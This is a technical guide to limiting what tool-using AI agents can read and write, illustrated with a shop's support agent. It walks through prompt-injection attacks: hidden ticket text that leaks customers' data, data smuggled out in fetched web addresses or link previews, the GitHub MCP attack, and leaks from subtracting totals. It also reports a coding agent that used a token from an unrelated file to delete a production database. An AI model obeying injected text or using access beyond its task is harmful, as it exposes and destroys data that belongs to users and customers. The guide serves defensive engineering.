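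The Model Context Protocol project points out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. This is a reason to label each tool for what it contributes, rather than give it one overall score or no label at all. A client can detect that an agent has both access to private data and a way to send it out only if someone has recorded which tools provide each.

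### The shop's eight tools

The table below applies the four questions to the support agent. The last column adapts SEAgent's integrity rating to record whether a result can contain text an outsider wrote, since such text could carry an injection.

| Tool | Level | Reason | Outsider's text in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_help | Low-risk read | It returns articles that the shop has already published | No |
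| read_ticket | Sensitive read | Customers put addresses, order details and complaints in their tickets | Yes |
| read_customer | Sensitive read | It returns one person's contact details and past orders | Possibly, in names and other fields that customers fill in |
| export_customers | Sensitive read | One call returns the same details for many people | Possibly, as above |
| fetch_url | External read | The request reaches whoever runs the address, and the address itself can carry data | Yes |
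| add_note | Low-risk write | Only staff see the note, and they can delete it | No |
| send_reply | High-impact write | The email leaves the shop, and nobody can recall it | No |
| issue_refund | High-impact write | Money leaves the shop, and getting it back may need the customer's cooperation | No |

A policy that guarded only the tools that change something would cover send_reply, issue_refund and add_note, even though add_note can do little harm. It would leave unguarded four other tools that can expose customers' data or send it outside the shop.

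The two customer lookups share a level, but a wrong call to read_customer exposes one customer, while a wrong call to export_customers could expose every customer. Google's treatment of Gmail suggests recording breadth (how many people's data a call can reach) alongside the level, so that a policy can allow the single lookup and refuse the export.

Some of these labels also depend on assumptions about the shop's systems. search_help is low-risk only while its index contains nothing but published articles. If a colleague adds internal drafts or a fraud-handling manual, the tool becomes a sensitive read without any change to its name, schema or code.

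## Choosing which reads need a check

Three of the six tool calls that settled the broken-kettle complaint were lookups. Checking every lookup takes time and sometimes stops honest work, so people who design defences for agents disagree about how many are worth checking. Some think an agent can read its user's own data freely, because no harm is done until it writes or sends something. Others think the sensitive read is itself the event to control. Shayoni and colleagues took the second view in NetInjectBench, where they counted an unsafe topology lookup as a failure whatever happened to the result.

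### The case for leaving reads open

People stop paying attention when software asks for approval too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users whose coding agent asked before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the 3% rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users are unlikely to think harder about a prompt for every lookup than about a prompt for every command.

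Most of the measurements come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Ji and colleagues used to test SEAgent. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a set of attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, which are hidden in the text that its tools return. Pairing tasks with goals gives 629 attacked cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

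In many of these cases, the user's task only requires reading, while the attacker needs a write. When the model had to choose its tools before seeing any outside text, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. For example, an agent that had picked only an email-reading tool could not send anything. This does not work for every task, because in 17% of cases the tools the task required were also enough for the attack.

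*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested free reads more directly. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request into a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request determines (such as a named recipient) and any steps that must come first. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan.

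A planner can't foresee every lookup, so this audit raises many false alarms. Of 73 harmless calls that it flagged, 32 only looked up the user's own data, mostly in chat channels. Shavit therefore sorted AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools by hand, before running the experiment:

- 44 local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chat, travel or banking data
- one external read, get_webpage, whose web address can carry data out
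- 24 writes or outward actions.

The table shows results on 76 test tasks when some reads skipped the audit. "Harmful step" means the first malicious call that is not a local read.

| What the audit checked | Attack success, counting from the first malicious call | Attack success at the harmful step | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | 45.7% | None |
| Every call | 3.3% | 2.0% | 31.1% |
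| Everything except local reads | 11.4% | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Everything except local reads and get_webpage | 14.9% | 5.8% | 17.5% |

Exempting the local reads from the check unblocked about a quarter of the blocked tasks and left attack success at the harmful step unchanged. Exempting the web fetch as well unblocked more tasks but nearly tripled attack success.

A check on reads would also miss many leaks, which is another reason to concentrate on writes. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used injected text to tell a simulated banking agent to email an attacker details such as the user's balance and address. The agent had already seen the data while doing the user's task. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the models, all of which are now old. Those lookups would have passed a check on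 whether the task needed the data, but a check on the outgoing email could have stopped the leak.

### CapLite: fixed writes, free reads

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, built a whole agent around this idea. It works in six steps:

1. Code sorts the tools into reads and writes by the verbs in their names and descriptions. It refuses to run any tool it can't classify.
2. A planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, fixes the list of writes. It leaves blanks for values it will have to look up. No later step can add, remove or reorder a write.
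3. A reader makes up to ten lookups, choosing each in light of what it has found so far. It can look up anything its tools reach, except that code refuses a lookup whose destination, such as a web address, does not appear in the user's request.
4. A binder fills the blanks by choosing among values that code has extracted from the results. For anything that decides whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient or an amount, it can choose only a value that the user stated.
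5. A composer writes free text, such as the body of an email.
6. Code checks each write once more before running it, and the model then writes a final answer for the user.

If a user asks the agent to email "whoever organised the meeting", the address appears only in a tool's result. CapLite then asks the user to confirm the address.

Xu and colleagues tested this design on 15 open models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters), using a newer version of AgentDojo with more attack cases. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked episodes, largely because the design prevents injected text from adding a write or changing its recipient. Without a defence, the same models carried out the attacker's goal 2,322 times, or in 16.7% of episodes. But when the researchers let the planner add writes after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded on the eight models used for this test.

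In exchange, CapLite finishes fewer tasks. Under attack, it completed 29.0% of user tasks, against 50.2% for the undefended agent. Without an attack, it completed 28.1%, against 59.4%. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan had missed or mistaken a write that the task needed. A stronger model does not obviously close the gap: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best performer with CapLite, completed 46.2% of attacked tasks with it and 77.9% undefended. The figures under attack are also flawed for every system, because some attacked tasks are impossible to finish. *AgentDojo* sometimes places the injection over the information the user needs, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows with a bill whose payment details disappear.

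### Why a web fetch is not an ordinary read

CapLite restricts the destination of a read because the address can carry data, which is also why the shop's fetch_url counts as an external read. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that sites commonly log the full addresses requested from them. An attacker can therefore tell an agent to fetch a page on the attacker's server with private text added to the end of the address. The request itself delivers the text, so the page can be blank.

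Xu and colleagues tested this attack on eight models, with 168 episodes for each system. Undefended agents made the request in 85 episodes. IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a planned graph of calls, let through 69, and Progent, which checks calls against a policy written by the model, let through 21. CapLite and CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, let through none. In these tests, IPIGuard always allowed every read-only tool, and Progent had its own list of always-allowed reads. That probably explains most of the difference, because get_webpage changes nothing, so a rule that allows read-only tools also allows it.

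CapLite's rule can miss web searches because it recognises a destination by words such as "url", "link" or "website" in an argument's name. A search tool might have only an argument called "query", and the published rules would let the reader put a customer's address in it. Tests on AgentDojo could not have exposed this gap, because its only external read, by Shavit's count, takes a web address. The Safe Url safeguard is broader. It is meant to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party, including through searches in OpenAI's Deep Research product. OpenAI then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

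### What these results leave out

Shavit's 2.0% could hardly have changed in a way that counted against free reads, because the measure ignores local reads by definition and so does not count any harm they do directly. The result is still somewhat informative, because free reads could have made it easier for malicious writes to get through and did not. In the full audit, a lookup can unlock a later step in the plan.

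Measured from the first malicious call of any kind, the attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 11.4%, because injected text could now make the agent take steps such as searching the user's email before the audit caught a later step. Shavit introduced the harmful-step measure after seeing this effect and reports both figures. He also acknowledges that the exemption would let through an attack that leaks data through reads alone.

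AgentDojo is unlikely to reveal such attacks because its attackers mostly want the agent to take an action, such as paying, booking or sending something. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, its leak cases cover only data in tools that the attacker controls, such as a security code that arrives by email. The percentages also come from an old agent, since Shavit replayed logs of GPT-4o from May 2024. When he ran a small live test with GPT-5.2, the model followed none of the 20 injections. A replay cannot show whether an agent would find another route after a block.

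CapLite's attack count of zero has a different limit. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover the text of a message or the final answer. In one of AgentDojo's attacks, the only goal is to make the agent include a particular sentence in its answer. Xu and colleagues excluded this attack's 20 cases per model from the count because it involves no write. In the episode they describe, CapLite repeated the attacker's sentence.

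That gap is serious for the online shop. Suppose a staff member tells the agent to answer a ticket from maria@example.com, and the ticket contains hidden text asking for another buyer's home address. With CapLite, the planner would commit one write, a reply to Maria. The reader could then look up the other buyer, because read_customer is a read and a customer number is not a destination, and the composer could put the address in the reply. The final check would pass because the request names Maria as the recipient. The shop would have emailed one customer's address to another, even though both of CapLite's guarantees held.

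Shavit's audit would probably miss this too if someone classed read_customer as a local read. Its plan would include a reply to Maria, but the request wouldn't specify what the reply should say. In AgentDojo, the person who reads the answer usually owns the mailbox or bank account. But a support agent reads other people's records and writes to strangers, so the records it looks up aren't "the user's own data".

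### The case for checking the read itself

Agents look up more than they need even when nobody attacks them. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) counted each unnecessary lookup of private data as a failure, whether or not anyone else saw the result. For instance, a banking agent asked to check a balance might also retrieve the transaction history and card details. The researchers wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set needed for the request.

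All seven models made unnecessary calls, averaging about 0.7 per request. They almost never did so when the request was precise, but made 2.7 times as many calls as necessary when it was vague. In a sample of 340 extra calls, human judges considered 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. The judges were more forgiving when the request was vague, which makes sense because someone who asks a vague question may well want some context.

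An unnecessary read adds risk even if the data goes no further than the user's own agent. Alizadeh and colleagues' attacks worked on data the agent had already seen, so every extra lookup gives such an attack more to take. Zhang and colleagues also found that telling the models exactly which tools they could use removed nearly all the excess calls without causing them to miss more of the necessary ones. When the list included spare tools, the models used more of them, roughly in proportion to how many there were. This is a good reason for the shop not to offer export_customers at all.

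Checks on sending can also be too weak to rely on alone. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that led five real agents, including Codex and Claude Code, to look up data and then send a message or disclose data in another way. In 759 of 2,337 runs (32.5%), the agent passed on data that the user had not asked it to share and the task did not need. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent sends the card number as well. A check on recipients alone would allow this message, because the auditor is the right recipient. A panel of language models judged which data was excessive, and the prompts were designed to trigger this kind of sharing, so the 32.5% is not an estimate for everyday use.

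*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes the case closest to the shop's. A simulated retail agent looked up a customer, and the tool returned a different matching customer first. That was enough for agents to change the wrong person's account and leak that person's data. Showing the agent every match reduced both errors, but even a masked list revealed the other customer's street name. The paper also warns that a lookup that checks a detail supplied by the user will work for anyone who knows that detail. The shop therefore needs more than an order number in a ticket to establish who is asking.

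### A rule for the support agent

Most of the disagreement comes down to who sees the output. Free reads suit a personal assistant that reports only to the owner of the data and can't send it elsewhere without a check. They don't suit an agent that reads one person's record while writing to another. The following rule covers both:

**A read can go unchecked if everyone who will see the output may see the data, and every exit is checked.**

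The output includes anything the agent produces after the read, such as an answer, a note or a message. An exit is any way data can reach someone else, including an email, a web request or a search query. A displayed answer can also be an exit, as in EchoLeak.

The check at an exit has to cover the content as well as the recipient. *The Claws in Plain Sight* proposes checking a call's purpose, destination and individual fields before it runs. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that screens every outgoing message and requires an agent to request approval to share a protected record with a named destination.

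A check on a read doesn't have to interrupt anyone. When the agent calls read_customer, code can compare the customer number with the account that the shop has verified for this ticket, and refuse if they differ. Here is how the rule applies to the shop's lookups when the agent is replying to a customer:

| Lookup | Who may see the output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| search_help | Anyone, since the articles are public | Leave unchecked |
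| read_ticket, for the ticket in hand | The customer who wrote it | Leave unchecked if the reply goes only to that customer |
| read_ticket, for any other ticket | Possibly someone else | Check that the same customer wrote it |
| read_customer | The customer whose record it is | Check the number against the verified account |
| export_customers | No customer | Don't give the agent this tool |
| fetch_url | Whoever runs the address sees the request | Check the address every time |

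If the agent instead worked for a staff member who may see every customer's record, and its answers reached only that person, the shop could leave read_customer unchecked. It would still need to check send_reply, fetch_url and any links in the displayed answer.

If staff ask the agent questions in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, everyone in the channel sees the answers. That may include contractors who have no need for customers' addresses, and the audience grows whenever someone joins. The rule then depends on what the least entitled member may see. A shared channel can also create a new way for data to leak. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links to show previews. If an injection gets the agent to post an attacker's link with customer data in the URL, the preview can send that data to the attacker as soon as the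 message appears, without anyone clicking the link. The shop can turn previews off or have code remove unapproved links before the agent posts.

Logs also widen the audience, but less visibly. An application that records every tool result also records what read_customer returned. The customer was entitled to see that record, but the log may also be open to developers or an outside monitoring company who were not. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) favours controls that follow the path data takes as well as its final destination, which would reveal such copies. The shop can leave the results out of the log or restrict the log to people who may already see customer records.

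Memory is a harder case because we may not know at the time of a read who will eventually see the data. If the agent saves facts from one conversation to use in later ones, a home address it looked up for Maria could appear in a reply to someone else next month. Unless the shop keeps a separate memory for each customer or checks what the agent saves, leaving read_customer unchecked would break the rule even when the agent looks up the right person.

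## Limiting what a sensitive read returns

An approved lookup can return far more than the task needs. If the shop's agent only needs to know when Maria bought her kettle, a full customer record also includes her phone number, her home address and everything else she has ordered. All of that stays in the conversation, where an attacker can use it later through an injection, as in the banking attacks by Alizadeh and colleagues.

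### Five ways to narrow a read

The limits below run from coarse to fine, apart from time, which can apply to any of the others.

| Limit | Example at the shop | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent can open customer records but not payroll | Leaks from systems unrelated to its job | Staff must handle tasks that need another system |
| Records | Only the customer on the open ticket | One customer getting another's data | Gift orders and duplicate accounts need another route |
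| Fields | Order date and refund status, but no address | Leaks of details the answer doesn't need | Someone must choose the fields for each kind of task |
| Rows | At most ten orders per call | Copying in bulk | Searches and totals go wrong if a row is missing |
| Time | Access ends when the ticket closes | Use of access that everyone has forgotten | Long tasks stop until someone renews it |

For the shop, the limit on records probably matters most. In the last section, code compared the customer number in a read_customer call with the verified account. In a stricter version, the agent calls read_customer with no arguments, and the application fills in the account for the open ticket. Hidden text then can't make the agent fetch another buyer's record, because the tool doesn't accept a customer number. The drawback is that the agent can't find the order for someone who received the kettle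 as a present, because the order is under the buyer's account. The shop could send those tickets to staff, or add a tool that reports only whether an order number is valid and still under guarantee.

The application should remove fields the task doesn't need before the model sees the result. If it only tells the model to ignore a customer's address, the address stays in the conversation. Free text is harder to filter. Code can mask a card number in a ticket because card numbers follow a pattern, but it will often miss an address a customer has written into a sentence.

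Row limits can themselves cause mistakes. The simulated retail agent in the last section changed the wrong person's account because the tool returned a different matching customer first, and a limit of one row would reproduce that error. A safer tool would return only a message that several customers match and another detail is needed.

Expiry stops new lookups but doesn't erase what the model has already read, so the application also has to end the conversation. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines both measures in a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and starts a temporary agent for each task. A "data minimizer" gives the temporary agent only the details the task requires, and the system discards that agent afterwards. An agent booking a trip to Paris never receives the user's social security number,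 so a compromised hotel service can't extract it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks on AgentSandbox succeeded an average of 4.3% of the time across the benchmark's four areas. Without a defence, the average was 44.4%, calculated from the paper's figures for each area (the paper's text gives 58.8%, which doesn't match those figures). AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of ordinary tasks, against 83.8% for the undefended agent. A coarser defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, let through 8.9% of attacks and completed only 71.2% of ordinary tasks. This suggests that fine limits can disrupt ordinary tasks less than coarse ones. But AgentSandbox also screens messages in both directions, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from giving the agent less data.

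### Counting the exposed records

Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers, and one of them hijacks the agent with hidden text in a ticket. Suppose also that the application allows 20 customer lookups per ticket. The number of records exposed is at most

hijacked tickets × lookups per ticket × records per lookup,

up to the size of the table. The figures below leave out the attacker's own record.

| What the agent can read | One hijacked ticket | Three hijacked tickets |
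|---|---|---|
| The whole table, through export_customers | 49,999 | 49,999 |
| Any customer, one per call, through read_customer | 20 | 60 |
| Only the customer on the ticket | 0 | 0 |

Removing the export tool achieves most of the reduction without hindering the support agent's work. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants one particular person's address, because a single lookup is enough. Stopping that attack requires binding the read to the ticket.

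The zeros hold only if the shop has matched each ticket to the right account. If it handles 6,000 tickets a month and mismatches one in 1,000, the agent will read the wrong customer's record six times that month, even without an attack. Limiting the fields returned reduces how much those mistakes expose. If a record has 12 fields and the task needs three, the six errors expose 18 values instead of 72.

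### Access wider than the task

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that can access a user's public and private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. An attacker files an issue in the user's public repository, instructing the agent to read the user's other repositories and publish what it learns about the user. The attack begins when the user asks the agent to look at the open issues. In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus followed the instructions and put the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary into a publicly readable pull request. The application asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

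The task concerned one repository, but the access key covered all of them. Ntousakis (2026) explains in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* that the key's privileges determine what the server can reach. A key limited to the public repository would have left the agent with nothing private to leak, although the user might then need a different key for the next task.

Invariant Labs, which offers software for enforcing such rules, suggests allowing one repository per session. Once the agent has used one repository, code blocks any call that names another. This would hinder a programmer who has to fix a library together with the program that uses it. Calls that name no repository, such as a request to list them all, need a separate rule, because the leaked data included project names.

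If one tool opens both public and private files, code can have trouble telling which reads are private. Ntousakis proposes either having the tool report how confidential each repository is or splitting it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. With separate tools, a developer can withhold the private one, but a legitimate task can then also fail because the model chose the wrong tool.

Databases have a similar problem when users share one account. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by writing database queries. Many companies connect such an agent through a shared account that can read more than most of its users are allowed to. The database checks only that account's permissions, so it can't apply each user's limits. In one example, a user asks for a guide to every tax table with a few sample rows from each, and the agent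 returns taxpayers' personal records from a restricted table that the user could not have opened directly.

The usual remedy is to run each query with the permissions of the person asking. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes this approach for Chrome Enterprise, Google's browser for companies. An employee who isn't allowed to open certain data can't reach it through an agent either. But a person's permissions may be much wider than the task requires. The Copilot attacks stole data that the victims were entitled to read. For the shop, the person asking is usually a customer, so a staff member's permissions would be far too wide.

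### Totals that reveal one person

A tool that returns only totals can still reveal a single person's value if someone compares two of them. Suppose an analyst may see tax totals but not individual records, and the North region has only one taxpayer. The analyst asks for the total across all regions and gets 5,210,000, then asks for the total without North and gets 5,168,000. The difference, 42,000, is that taxpayer's bill.

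A rule that refuses totals for small groups wouldn't catch this if the other regions contain thousands of people, because both queries then cover large groups. The check has to compare each query with earlier ones and refuse it if the two groups differ by only a few people. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking what the agent has disclosed over the whole session. They also mention query budgets, which cap the number of questions, and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's effect on the result. Budgets frustrate analysts who have many legitimate questions, and noise makes every total slightly wrong. An attacker could also spread the queries over several sessions, so the shop or company would also need to track queries by user.

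Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack, trying each 25 times on every system. The attacker planned the queries in the first version, and in the second gave the agent a broad goal and let it plan them.

| System | Success when the attacker planned | Success when the agent planned |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
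| Databricks' agent | 0% | 4% |

The 4% for Databricks is one success in 25. On one open-source agent, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with any of three other models lowered the success rate from 44% to between 16% and 32% when the attacker did the planning, and from 40% to 8% or less when the agent did. These rates don't measure subtraction attacks alone, because an attempt could also succeed through an account with too much access, and any unauthorized effect counted as a success.

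### Prompt Flow Integrity

A single agent that reads untrusted text needs tight limits on everything else it can read. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two so that only one part needs those limits. An untrusted agent reads the untrusted text and can reach only public data, while a trusted agent has the user's full access but doesn't see that text.

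Suppose a user asks for the date and location of a conference, to be sent to a colleague by email:

1. The trusted agent receives the request and searches the web. Its access token opens everything the user has allowed, including private files.
2. Code stores the search results and gives the trusted agent placeholders, such as #DATA1, in their place. Any instructions hidden in the results stay out of its context.
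3. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract a date and a location from #DATA1. The untrusted agent sees the raw page, but its own token opens only public data. By default, it opens nothing at all.
4. Code turns the extracted date and location into new placeholders and returns them to the trusted agent.
5. The trusted agent writes the email using the placeholders, and code fills in the real values when the email goes out.

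Before sending the email, the system alerts the user that it contains untrusted data. It does this whenever untrusted data enters an action that the untrusted agent could not take itself. It also requests approval before the trusted agent follows instructions it found in the data, such as an installation guide. Hidden text on the conference page can therefore make the untrusted agent return a wrong date, but can't make it open the user's mailbox.

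Kim and colleagues tested the design on modified versions of AgentDojo and AgentBench, a benchmark that includes tasks with files. They counted an attack as successful if the agent followed injected instructions or used false data, such as a phishing link, in an action that needed the user's privileges.

| Measure | Undefended agent | Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks attacked successfully | 81.4% | 0% |
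| AgentDojo tasks completed | 81.4% | 61.9% |
| File tasks attacked successfully | 100% | 0% |
| File tasks completed | 89.5% | 68.4% |

The attack rate was also zero on the other models tested, all from 2024. The defense made about a fifth of the tasks fail, and it used 63% more time and 91% more tokens on AgentDojo. Of 108 such failures, 76% happened because the model mishandled the placeholders, so a newer model might fail less often.

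The zero depends partly on how attacks were counted, because an attack counted as stopped if the system warned the user. Prompt Flow Integrity raised 144 alerts on AgentDojo, about 1.5 per task, compared with 399 from asking about every tool call. Users who see alerts this often may still approve harmful actions out of habit, a problem Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The protection against hidden commands that try to open private data is stronger, because the untrusted agent lacks access to that data whether or not anyone reads an alert.

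At the shop, the untrusted agent would read the ticket but have no access to read_customer. The trusted agent would still need to know whose record to open. If it took an order number from the ticket, it would be using untrusted data in a privileged call, and every ticket would raise an alert. Taking the customer number from the verified account instead avoids this, so the two limits work well together.

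### Which websites a browser agent may read

In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops a page from one origin (roughly, a website) from reading a page from another. If someone has a bank's page and an attacker's page open, the attacker's page can't read the balance. But an AI agent built into the browser may be able to read both pages.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's proposed way to limit which sites an agent in Chrome can read and act on. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant and puts each one in either a read-only set or a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. Hidden text in the recipe then couldn't make the agent open the user's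 webmail or post private data on the recipe site.

Chrome also withholds parts of a page in this design. Web pages often contain iframes, which show content from another site, such as an advert. If that site isn't in either set, the browser doesn't pass the iframe's content to the model. The gating function receives no web content, so an attacker's page can't influence it directly. Chrome checks any new site before the agent opens it and restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones.

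The design can't prevent every leak. Webmail holds private messages and can send them, so a task that requires writing an email puts private data and a way to send it out in the same set. The gating function may also exclude a site that the task turns out to need. Parker expected some such friction and wrote that Google had started with a simpler version that "just tracks the read-writeable set". That version could not let the agent read the recipe site while blocking clicks and typing there.

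A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents at the University of Washington. They built test pages and asked each agent to summarise them, answer questions about them or fill in a text box. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice below because it has a separate Agent Mode.

| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Reads a masked password | Types on the page if the user asks |
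|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | If logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
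| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Except passwords |

An agent that can both read another site's frame and type on the page can carry data between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. A page with hidden instructions got the agent to read a frame from another site and enter its content into a form that submitted itself. The attack also worked in the other direction, with a malicious frame obtaining data from the page around it. That version is more worrying in practice, because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them, but many pages with private data carry adverts in frames.

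Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access the attack requires, but they didn't follow the simple injections in the test. The study was not designed to find sophisticated ones, so these refusals are weak evidence of safety. Google, Microsoft and Brave responded to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

Chrome's agent read the frames even though Google's published design included withholding unrelated ones. The cause may be the simplified first release or the test itself, since a gating function could reasonably treat a frame as relevant when the user asks for a summary of the page. The agent was also very new. Google launched auto browse, the feature that clicks and types for the user, on January 28, during the test period.

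It is unclear whether Chrome has since closed the gap. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting its defences in response to real use. In August, Berschadski described agents as limited to sites "strictly relevant to the immediate task". Neither mentions a separate read-only set or how frames are handled. Until someone repeats the Washington test on a current version, a company deploying Chrome's agent should assume that it can read everything on a page, including adverts.

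### Credentials turn a read into a write

A password, key or token usually works for whoever presents it. An agent that reads one can do anything the credential allows, provided it can also send a request. If the credential leaks, an outsider can use it without the agent. A read-only tool that can open files containing keys is therefore as dangerous as the most powerful key in those files.

The clearest reported case is PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its production database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the database. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised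 this, and warns that some details came from the chatbot's own account, which may be unreliable. Railway confirmed the deletion itself.

A policy that listed the agent's tools and marked file reading as harmless would not have addressed the danger. Confining the agent to the files for its task would have kept the token out of reach, but it would also have blocked some tasks that need settings stored elsewhere. Developers can also keep credentials away from the agent entirely and have other software attach them to approved requests (see "Enforcing the limits outside the model").

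Chrome does something similar with saved passwords. Parker writes that the model has no direct access to them and that the browser asks the user before using one to sign in to a site. But a credential can also appear in an ordinary result. In the Washington tests, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode read passwords that the page displayed only as dots. A mailbox may contain login codes, and a customer locked out of an account may paste a password-reset link into a support ticket. The shop should have code remove such links before read_ticket returns the text, because anyone who obtains a working link can take over the account.

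## Authorizing high-impact writes

Before a shop's agent can refund a customer, it has to propose a tool call that names the order and the amount. Code can check both before any money leaves the shop's account. A read is harder to check in advance, because the harm depends on what the result contains and who sees it later.

The body of an email is harder to judge than an order number, because it can contain anything, while an order number only has to belong to the customer. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a gateway that checks tool calls against a policy. On AgentDojo, it blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that needed a write (88.9%). In one attack it missed, the agent sent a phishing link to a real colleague, so the recipient looked legitimate. A command's effect can also be unclear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents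 harming files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

### Five controls, in order

Whoever deploys an agent can limit a write in five ways. It makes sense to consider them in this order, because the earlier ones leave less to anyone's judgement while the agent is running:

1. Remove the tool.
2. Cap how much it can do.
3. Check each call against a record that an attacker can't edit.
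4. Ask a person.
5. Make the action reversible.

Removing a tool from an agent interferes least with its other work when the tools are narrow. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that pays a company's bills. Approving a payment, executing it and adding a payee are separate functions, and the coordinating agent can add a payee but can't approve or execute a payment. In Shavit's audit, a plain list of the tools each task needed provided most of the protection.

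A cap is useful when code can't check whether a value is right. If one cup in a set of six arrives broken, the agent has to work out a partial refund, and the amount may not appear in any record. Code can still reject any refund above a fixed limit.

Shayoni and colleagues' policy gate applied the third control when it compared configuration changes with approval records. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version. For each tool that changes something or sends data out, the system lists the arguments an attacker could exploit and where each value may come from. By default, the recipient of a payment must appear in the user's request or in content from a source that the user named and whose identity the platform has verified. The order number for a refund must appear in the request or in the user's own records. The agent can't delete a code repository unless the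 request names it. A model adjusts these rules to the task using only trusted input, and ordinary code enforces them.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks force the agent to change its plans as it learns more. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.3% of cases, against 37.4% to 61.8% for undefended agents. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 45.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.3%.

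One failed task was a request to pay an electricity bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have forged, so ROPE blocked the payment. A list of approved payees kept by staff would solve this for regular suppliers. ROPE also can't verify that the agent picked the right value from a trusted record, so an injection might lead to a refund for a different order by the same customer.

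### Progent: a policy drafted for each task

An agent that handles many kinds of tasks needs different limits for each, and nobody can write them all by hand. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts the limits and code enforces them.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a fixed recipient. Code applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an error message and can try something else.

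The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy may need to change. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides yes. An attacker may have written part of that result, so code has to check the proposal.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

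A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

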